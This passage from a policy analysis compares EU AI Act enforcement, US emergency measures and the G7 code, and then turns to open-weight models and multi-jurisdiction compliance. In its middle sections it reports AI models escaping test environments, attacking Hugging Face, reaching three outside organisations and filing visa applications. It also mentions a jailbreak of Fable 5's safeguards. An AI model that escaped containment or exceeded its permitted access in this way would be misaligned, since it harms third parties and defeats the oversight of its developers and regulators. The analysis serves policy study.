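| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a right to reply |

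The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first requesting measures. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which is surprising because a withdrawal is the harsher measure. All measures must still be necessary and appropriate, so a recall would be hard to justify if fixing the model would be enough.

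A provider can avoid a confrontation by offering commitments during the dialogue. If it promises, for example, to isolate its test computers from the internet, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. This is probably the cheapest outcome for a careful developer, and it deals with the risk sooner than a fine would.

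*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which came into force on 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

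This power to block models is the closest EU counterpart to the Commerce Department's letter, and a provider might challenge it on similar grounds. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in fines, and the provider could argue that a power to block models doesn't fit either description. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act faster.

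A provider can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph calculates that the 3 per cent maximum would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The two limits, 3 per cent of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that figure, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so a start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory owe three-quarters of it. For most other violations of the Act, small firms face the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate and would be unlikely to demand anything near the maximum from a start-up. Still, the maximum fine is largest relative to turnover for the smallest providers,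 which is hard to reconcile with the relief the EU gives them elsewhere.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can see every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file if they agree to keep it confidential. For withdrawals, companies have further rights under the EU's general product safety rules, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of the law. Under those rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and hear the company first unless the matter is too urgent.

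The Court of Justice can review all these decisions, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

### The first EU requests

Reports give different dates for the first requests under Article 91 because the Commission sent more than one round. The first round went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives this date, which matches Euractiv's report from the same week. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's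 en la Web.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 allows fines for ignoring such a request. Besides the copyright questions described earlier, the AI Office asked providers of upper-tier models about their duties under Article 55.

A separate inquiry concerns the summer's break-ins. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a Claude model reached the internet during one of Anthropic's tests and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, listed three topics: security, external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether companies test models in environments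 that the models cannot escape.

The requests to the two companies became public on 14 October. In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if the Commission opens proceedings in December, they will start about five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

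The attack also happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, and the regulation on proceedings contains no rule on conduct before that date. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct in July, though the Commission could still fine it for a misleading answer in October.

### Models in testing and internal use

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, because both happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer creates and uses only for scientific research.

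Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw that an agent might escape during a test, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped by accident. The limit for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission, because it concerns trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

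A Commission official gave the opposite view in the same article, according to Bot Mutiny. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

The comparison gives a reason for the EU to have a rule, but does not show where the Act contains one. A better argument starts from Article 2(1), which lists the companies and uses that the Act covers. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines three ways the Act might cover AI used only inside a company. The company might have put the system into service by giving it to its own staff, the company might have an EU establishment that uses the system, or someone in the EU might use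 the system's output. Pistillo still considers the question open.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act covers only the period before any use, internal or external. On this reading, the Act would apply to a model that a company's engineers use every day to write code, but not to one still in training. However, under the Act's definition, a company puts an AI system into service for its own use only if that use is in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in California, so whether the argument applies to them would depend on what their European offices do with the model.

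The case is stronger for models that are already on sale. The Next Web reported that two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI had offered Sol to partners since late June. If Sol was on the EU market by the time of the attack, the test was not "prior to" its release, and the exclusion would not apply to Sol. Whether the exclusion applies to the research model, which played the largest confirmed role, would remain in dispute.

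The Act also seems inconsistent about development before release. The Commission expects providers in the upper tier to assess and reduce risks from the main training run through the rest of a model's life, but Article 2(8) exempts development before release. One way to reconcile the two is to let developers experiment freely but require them to show, once they release a model, that they managed its risks during development. The Commission could then treat a badly secured test as evidence of a poor risk assessment. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry said the incidents could count as a failure of that kind.

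An exemption for research is proportionate in most cases. Developers run thousands of experiments, nearly all of them harmless, and paperwork for each one would slow down safety research as well as product development. But the exemption works poorly when an experiment can attack other companies' computers. The Commission's solution covers those cases only after the damage is done, so a developer cannot know before a test whether the Act will apply to it. Lawmakers could instead extend the duties of secure containment and incident reporting, which careful developers already carry out, to tests of the most capable models.

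### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports these figures from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. At the end of July, The Next Web reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Both counts for the unit are far below the 100 staff that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter recommended in 2025.

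A staff of 40 can send letters to 30 providers, but it will have more trouble reading all the answers, testing models, and defending its decisions against companies that can easily hire more lawyers and experts. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office had too few resources for its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, while access was still voluntary.

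To stretch its capacity, the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers, so it does not have to discover every problem itself. It will probably still have to focus on a few large cases. Having too few inspectors also makes the rules less proportionate, because a careful company still pays for all the documentation, while a careless one can skip that expense and risk an inspection.

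### Reputation as the G7's only sanction

An organisation found to be ignoring the Hiroshima code faces bad publicity at most. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the code's reporting framework, which attaches no consequence to their models' break-ins.

A public report can still create some legal risk, because a consumer protection agency or an investor may be able to use it against a company that describes safeguards it does not have. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but also to be vague.

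### Speed and safeguards

| Action | Speed | Notice | Reasons | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: export control letter | Hours | None required | Legal provisions, but no public evidence | Limited by the 2018 Act |
| US: request to OpenAI | At once; broad launch 12 days later | Informal talks | None published | No formal decision to challenge |
| EU: interim measures | No fixed minimum | Can be skipped if urgent | Apparent infringement and urgent risk | Court of Justice |
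| EU: fine | Months at least | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply | Written findings and access to the file | Court of Justice, which can change the amount |
| G7: bad publicity | Not applicable | None | None | None |

The American method is the fastest that any government has used against a model so far. Speed matters if a jailbreak lets criminals attack hospitals, because the attacks could continue during three weeks of written observations. The EU's interim measures could in principle be almost as quick, but the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk. It could also keep a model off only the European market, whereas Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access after the Commerce Department's letter.

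Export controls have a more basic weakness, which became visible a month later. Because they restrict who may use a technology, they can keep a foreign hacker away from a model but do nothing about a model that escapes from its American developer's own test, where no foreigner is using it. The EU's rules on risk assessment and security are aimed at that failure, though lawyers dispute whether those rules apply before release.

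Court review in the EU is more complete but slow. An ordinary case can take years, although the Court can suspend a decision in the meantime. Few developers could wait that long to sell a model that will be out of date within months, so the reasons an authority must give at the start may protect them more than the court's eventual judgment.

The Commerce Department could offer some of that protection and still act quickly. It could let each emergency letter expire after two weeks unless renewed with written reasons, and show the company its evidence, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Anthropic would still have had to shut down its models on 12 June. But to keep the letter in force after 26 June, the department would have had to explain what was wrong with Fable 5 and what Anthropic had to do to bring it back.

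## Open-weight models

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download and run. It can take down the download page, but copies that people have already saved will keep working.

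A model can be open-weight without being open source. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included everything the standard definition of open source requires about training data. Outsiders can therefore study how an open-weight model works, but they usually can't examine its training data.

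### What the developer gives up

Many of the duties described so far depend on control over the model. Providers in the EU's upper tier must monitor how people use a model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. The developer must report serious incidents once it learns of them, but it may learn of them from news reports. It cannot limit a risky model to vetted customers or exclude foreigners, as the Commerce Department demanded of Anthropic. Its fixes reach only users who download the new version. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

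The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would make the conflict explicit. Its threshold is $100 million in training costs, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the price of compute given earlier. The bill would cover the large model (3 × 10^26 FLOP), whose developer could hardly shut it off after publishing the weights.

Open-weight models give users control that the developer would otherwise keep. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a university can examine the model's inner workings. Nobody can suddenly cut off their access, which mattered more to European companies after the Fable 5 shutdown. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software, and that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 per cent when it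 switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4.

### Marginal risk

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that lawmakers should look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds compared with closed models or older technology. The reason is that criminals who can get help from an open model can also get it from existing tools such as search engines.

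Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 100 amateurs can carry out a certain cyberattack with a search engine, 5 with a closed model that blocks most such requests, and 12 with an open model whose safeguards they have removed. The open model's marginal risk is then 10 additional successful attackers per 100 amateurs compared with the search engine, and 7 compared with the closed model.

Marginal risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. If 11 amateurs succeed with a rival's existing open model and 12 succeed with the new one, the new model adds only 1. A series of releases could raise the number from 2 to 12 without any single developer adding much, so regulators who use marginal risk also need to track the total.

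In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found little good evidence that open models added much risk. Propagandists have more trouble spreading disinformation than writing it. Studies warning that models could help people make biological weapons had not accounted for the same information being on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. The clearest harm came from open image generators, which people were already using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

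Open models have improved so much since then that the findings on cyberattacks and weapons need retesting. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

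Other measures give similar results. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index. In June, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December. Across 18 benchmarks, however, Dborin found an almost constant lag of just under five months. Raschka's figure for 3 December, from a related index, suggests that the prediction was wrong.

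All these figures compare public models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

A lag of a few months gives defenders some time. If a closed model is very good at finding software flaws, a power company with access to it has perhaps three to six months to repair its systems before anyone can download an equally able model. Ergo's overall score equals that of Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June shutdown. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, less than six months later. The equal score is a good reason to test whether Ergo is as skilled at hacking as Fable 5, though it does not prove that it is.

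### The exemption in Article 53(2)

The EU gives open models lighter duties if they stay below the systemic-risk line. According to the European Commission's FAQ, their providers do not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- prepare documentation for downstream developers
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

Providers of open-weight models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The Commission reasons that published weights already make a model fairly transparent but reveal little about its training data or how the provider dealt with copyright.

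This reasoning is stronger for the documents meant for authorities than for those meant for customers. A company that makes a job-screening tool has the same duties whether the underlying model is open or closed, and published weights do not replace the information about training data that a closed model's provider would give the company.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set three conditions for the exemption.

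**The licence must be free and open.** Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Licences that limit use to research or require large companies to ask for permission do not qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 2 would fail because it restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Providers may require users to credit them, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

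**The provider must not charge for the model.** A provider counts as charging if it makes academic use free but charges for commercial use, offers the model only on a website with advertisements, or collects users' personal data for anything except security. It may sell optional extras, such as technical support, if the model works without them.

The provider must publish enough to make the model usable. This includes the weights, the architecture, and information on the model's inputs, outputs, abilities and limits, and on what someone needs to build it into a product.

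The conditions on licences and payment make sense mainly as a way to reserve the relief for developers who give their work away, many of them universities and non-profits. They have little to do with danger, since charging large companies for a model doesn't make it riskier.

A model in the upper tier loses the exemption completely. If the small model (6 × 10^24 FLOP) is open and meets the conditions, its provider has only two of the four duties in Article 53. At 10^25 FLOP, the provider takes on the other two, along with the risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties in Article 55. A closed model's provider already has all four Article 53 duties, so crossing the threshold adds fewer new ones. An open developer near the threshold therefore has more to gain than a closed one from training a slightly smaller model or persuading the Commission that its model is an exception.

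Some upper-tier duties need a different emphasis for open models. Protecting the weights from thieves is useful only until the developer publishes them. Testing before release matters more, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Testers should also assume that users will remove the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable on that assumption, a provider following the Code of Practice cannot publish the weights, though it might still be able to offer the model through an API.

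### The United States: American and Chinese open models

President Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, but not to restrict open weights for now.

President Trump's administration has gone further in the same direction. Its August 2026 framework is still secret, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett likewise reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the White House's review would exempt open models. Officials may still review them later if their capabilities suddenly jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*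 (2026) on 新华网, the website of China's state news agency.

Most of the American industry wanted this result. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Bloomberg, describes a letter in which 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, asked policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

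The exemption gives companies an incentive to publish a model's weights, even though they cannot withdraw the model afterwards. If two American companies build equally capable models, the one that keeps its model closed may have to wait for officials to approve its first customers, while the one that publishes its weights does not.

Chinese open models raise separate concerns, mostly about dependence and copying. US officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. The programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Kimi, and a US government website used a model from Alibaba.

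Officials have considered several responses. According to Axios, one was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that as of mid-October no Chinese open-weight developer had been listed for copying, though there were bans on government purchases. The milder plan under discussion in November would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

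Disclosure might embarrass a company into switching suppliers, but it would not stop a criminal from running Kimi at home. Export controls cannot do much either because, as Reddie observes, nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. The US government has more influence before a model is trained. In November, it restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This may slow the next Chinese model, but it does not affect those already published.

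### The G7 code

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct applies its 11 actions to open and closed models in much the same way, although several are harder for open developers, who can look for misuse after release only from the outside. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the emphasis on watermarks in the code and similar documents, because watermarks for language models did not survive changes to the model.

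Since the code is voluntary, this places little burden on open developers, who can explain in the OECD's questionnaire why they cannot do something. A binding rule with the same wording would be much less proportionate, because it would punish developers for not doing things they cannot do.

### The same release from Paris and from Hangzhou

Suppose a company publishes the weights of the medium model (4 × 10^25 FLOP) under a licence that meets the EU's conditions. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, is about this size. In one case the company is in Paris, and in the other it is in Hangzhou and has no office in Europe.

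Under EU law, both companies have nearly the same duties. Uploading a model to a public site where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market. The model is above the systemic-risk line, so the exemption does not apply. Both companies must notify the Commission, fulfil all four duties in Article 53, and assess and reduce the model's risks under Article 55. The Hangzhou company must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the Commission accepted that the model was too far behind the best models to belong in the upper tier, both companies would need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

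In practice, the Commission has far more power over the Paris company, which has an office, staff and a bank account in the EU. It can fine the Hangzhou company too, but would probably need help from Chinese authorities to collect the fine. The Commission could order either company to withdraw the model, but thousands of users might already have copies. The website that hosts the download is not the provider under the guidelines, so the rules for models do not apply to it.

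A developer in Hangzhou might comply anyway if it wants European customers. DeepSeek has published a training summary, though it was graded poorly, and Alibaba has business with Siemens to protect. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information showed that it expects providers to have already appointed their representatives. A developer that earns nothing in Europe has much less reason to answer such a request.

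A developer could also try to avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, a European company that built the model into a product for the EU market anyway would count as the model's provider. It would have to document and test a model it did not train, without the training records. Duties meant for the world's largest AI developers could therefore fall on a start-up that overlooked the exclusion.

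| System | Duties | Enforcement in Paris | Enforcement in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All of Articles 53 and 55; the Hangzhou company also needs a representative | Fines and orders work, but cannot recall copies | Depends on the company's business in Europe |
| US federal government | None | Nothing to enforce | Chip controls and trade restrictions, which do not depend on this model's risks |
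| California, New York, Illinois | None, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP | Nothing to enforce | Nothing to enforce |
| G7 | Voluntary report | Bad publicity | Little, and the company may not be eligible to report |

The EU's rules therefore cost the Paris company more than a Chinese rival that ignores them, even if their models are equally dangerous. This is a problem for the second and third questions about proportionality as well as the first, because the Paris company pays for protection that Europeans do not fully get if they can easily download the rival's untested model.

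### Are lighter rules for open models proportionate?

Supporters of lighter rules point out that open models let small companies compete without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition. Open models also help defenders. A rural hospital, for example, can use one to look for weaknesses in its own network without waiting for officials to approve it as a trusted partner.

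Supporters of open-weight models can also argue that closed models are less secure than they seem. A researcher at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. For some dangers, controls elsewhere may work better than controls on models. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is buying it, which helps no matter which model a criminal used.

Critics of open-weight release worry most about mistakes that nobody can reverse. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could not have withdrawn it, and the flaw would have stayed in every copy. The developer of a closed model can also notice a suspicious customer and block the account.

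The case for lighter rules on open-weight models is convincing for paperwork and for duties that require control after release. It is much weaker for testing before release, because open developers can test as well as closed ones and have no later chance to prevent harm. The EU roughly follows this distinction, exempting open models below the systemic-risk threshold from documentation and requiring full testing of those above it. The main weaknesses of the EU's approach are that it relies on compute to set the threshold and has limited power over developers abroad.

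The US framework leaves out open-weight models, which should be its priority because nobody can withdraw them after publication. The US could invite American developers of highly capable open models to submit them before publication, on the same voluntary terms as other developers. This would delay a release by a company like Amazon by a few weeks.

Moonshot would probably decline such an invitation, but the government does not need its consent. Officials have to negotiate for access to test a closed model, but they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro like anyone else, remove its safeguards and find out what it can do. They could then warn hospitals and power companies within days. The EU's AI Office could do the same without using any of its legal powers, if its 36 evaluators had the time.

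## One developer under three systems

A company that sells a foundation model in both Europe and the United States has to follow several sets of rules. Two hypothetical companies show how those rules fit together. One is a large American developer with the large model from the earlier comparison, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In this example, the model is also very good at hacking. The other is a small European developer with customers in the United States. It built the small model from that comparison, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

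### A large American developer

The American company has more than $500 million in revenue, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and takes part in the voluntary US review and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The model is its first in the EU's upper tier. Training takes about 70 days on 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. Under the rules as they stood in December 2026, the company's calendar could look like this.

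| Date | What the company does | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Estimates that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | EU |
| By 1 March | Notifies the Commission; starts the main training run with its security measures in place | EU |
| By 29 March | Approves its safety framework | EU |
| By 5 April | Sends the framework to the AI Office | EU |
| 10 May | Finishes training; asks US officials whether the model is a covered frontier model | US federal (voluntary) |
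| 10 May to 7 June | Tests the model for 20 business days, with external evaluators | EU |
| 9 June | Gives US officials access for 30 days | US federal (voluntary) |
| 9 July | Gives trusted partners access | US federal (voluntary) |
| 21 July | Releases the model, with the EU model report, customer documentation and training summary, and California's transparency report | EU and California |
| From 1 January 2028 | Publishes a framework under Illinois law and has an auditor check it every year | Illinois |
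| By 21 January 2028 | Updates the EU model report | EU |
| Once a year | Updates its answers to the OECD's questionnaire | G7 (voluntary) |

The EU's paperwork starts earliest, but the US review causes the longest wait. EU law lets the company release the model as soon as it has finished its tests and documents. The voluntary US procedure adds 42 days, 30 with officials and 12 with partners, if the partner stage takes as long as it did for GPT-5.6. The company could shorten the wait by a month by giving officials access on 10 May, while its own tests are still running, but officials reportedly prefer to see a model as close to release as possible.

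In the Skadden law firm briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans and to arrange security clearances for staff who will deal with the classified test. A company that doesn't take part faces no legal penalty, but they think it may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

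The EU's deadline may also come before the public launch. If one of the trusted partners is a bank in Frankfurt, the company has probably placed the model on the EU market on 9 July, so its EU documents are due that day instead of 21 July.

Before then, the company needs an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with the AI Office on its behalf. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A large American company can usually appoint its European subsidiary at little cost, but a small foreign developer with no office in Europe has to pay an outside firm to take on this uncomfortable role.

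After release, the company may have to report the same accident several times. Suppose it learns at noon on 1 September that it has lost control of the model and that a person has died as a result. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 September, to the EU by 11 September and to California by 16 September. The company can use one investigation for all four reports, but it will have to write the first two before it knows much.

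The White House would expect a report too. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told all AI companies on 9 October to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. A careful company would still comply, given what happened to Anthropic in June.

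### A small European developer

The European company has much less to do. Its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it has only the four basic duties in Article 53, and it can use the shorter list of domains in its training summary. It needs no safety framework or external evaluators. It also needs no EU representative, because it is based in the EU.

Selling to Americans adds few obligations because the model's training compute is far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the public in California can use the model, the company must also publish a summary of its training data under the state's AB 2013. The company can join the Hiroshima reporting framework if it thinks customers will read its answers.

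The company's difficulty is with the US review. If its model turns out to be good at hacking, the company must decide whether to come forward under rules it has never seen, like the security company with the tuned copy. Its staff may also be unable to take part in the classified work, because the US normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens.

American customers may add requirements through their contracts. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, that voluntary terms tend to end up in procurement standards, industry guidance and contracts. An American hospital might then ask a 30-person company for the same assurances it asks of OpenAI. The documentation that EU law requires for downstream developers would provide some of those assurances.

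In the same guide, Hayes and colleagues advise businesses to design products that can switch to another model if a release is late. A small European supplier with a slightly weaker but dependable model could market it as the fallback.

### What the companies can reuse

Much of the American company's work can serve several regulators.

| Document | Where else it helps | What the company still has to do |
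|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | State laws and the Hiroshima report | Write a public version and use the states' definitions |
| EU training summary | California's AB 2013 | Adapt it to California's questions |
| First incident report | EU, states and White House | Check each definition and deadline |
| External audit under the Joint Commitment | Illinois, from 2028 | Show that the auditor meets the state's rules on competence and independence |

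The EU framework is the best one to write first because its four compulsory risks include all the dangers in the state laws, as well as large-scale manipulation. The company can base the others on it. Answering the OECD's questions about risk management should then take only a few days' work.

Illinois could reject an auditor who satisfies the White House, so a company would do well to choose one who meets the stricter state rules from the start.

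Reuse is also risky for the developer. If the developer copies a detailed promise from its EU framework into the version it publishes in California and then breaks that promise, the state can seek a penalty. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to publish less than they tell the AI Office.

Other duties add up. The company must notify the Commission, register in New York, and file a statement and pay a share of the supervisor's costs in Illinois. It must also have the model tested twice for hacking ability, first by its external evaluators and then by the US government. The government's test is secret, so the company can hardly present it to the AI Office as evidence. But a test by evaluators the company chose would not satisfy the National Security Agency. Testing twice is defensible for a model that may be able to break into a power company, but registering in several states with the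 same information is harder to justify.

### Conflicts between the rules

A company can handle extra work by hiring more staff, but it cannot resolve a real conflict between requirements that way. At least two such conflicts have already occurred.

| Conflict | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A US nationality ban cuts off foreign customers | Happened in June; lifted after almost three weeks |
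| The US asks developers to keep new models from British testers | Happened in September; reportedly reversed in October |
| US secrecy terms stop a developer from answering an EU information request | Hypothetical |
| The US objects to an EU evaluation of an unreleased model | Hypothetical |
| US export rules cover test results that the EU requires | Hypothetical |

The British case shows how a voluntary US review can affect another government. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. According to the think tank CEPA, both the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before it went on sale. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US had tested them. Anthropic did not give the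 institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

A US official explained the request by saying the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems first. That aim is understandable, but British hospitals and banks run much the same software as American ones. In mid-October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report that the administration had changed its mind. American developers can now give the British government early access without displeasing Washington.

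Anthropic broke no British law by withholding its model, because the UK's testing is voluntary. In the EU, the AI Office can require access to a model under Article 92. If it did so while the White House was asking Anthropic to withhold the model, the company would have to refuse one of them and might face a fine in Europe. The reported reversal concerns Britain, so it does not settle how the White House would treat a request from the EU.

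The AI Office could often avoid the clash by waiting. It has less reason to insist on access while a model is still with US officials and nobody in Europe can use it. The conflict would become serious if the developer were already running the model in its European offices, or if the model had escaped during testing and affected European computers.

The conflict over secrecy may also be limited. Executive Order 14409 lists nondisclosure among the conditions for government access, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whom the condition binds. Levi and colleagues describe the conditions as protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. If the nondisclosure condition binds only officials, the developer is still free to answer the AI Office.

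If the terms also bind the developer, they might forbid it to reveal how the model did on the classified test. The EU would then lack the US government's verdict, but the company could still send the AI Office its own test results, and the Office could run its own evaluation. The greater danger is that a developer uses American secrecy as an excuse to withhold other information. The US and the EU could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of what a developer may never share and treating everything else as open to the AI Office.

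US export controls could complicate a developer's reporting to the EU's AI Office. The model report includes random samples from each test, and a sample from a hacking test might contain a working attack program. US export rules cover some information needed for cyberattacks, so sending the report to Brussels might require a licence. No such case is publicly known, and the AI Office could avoid the problem by accepting samples with the dangerous code removed.

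### Nationality limits and foreign customers

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export control letter it received in June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A customer in Milan whose product depended on Fable 5 therefore had no time to move to another model.

The ban also affected firms with staff in more than one country. Legion, the legal technology company that sued the US government, said that losing access for its Canadian teams had significantly harmed its business. European customers could have claimed that Anthropic had broken their contracts, but many contracts excuse a supplier who is obeying a government order. Customers therefore bear most of this risk unless they negotiate for a refund or a right to end the contract.

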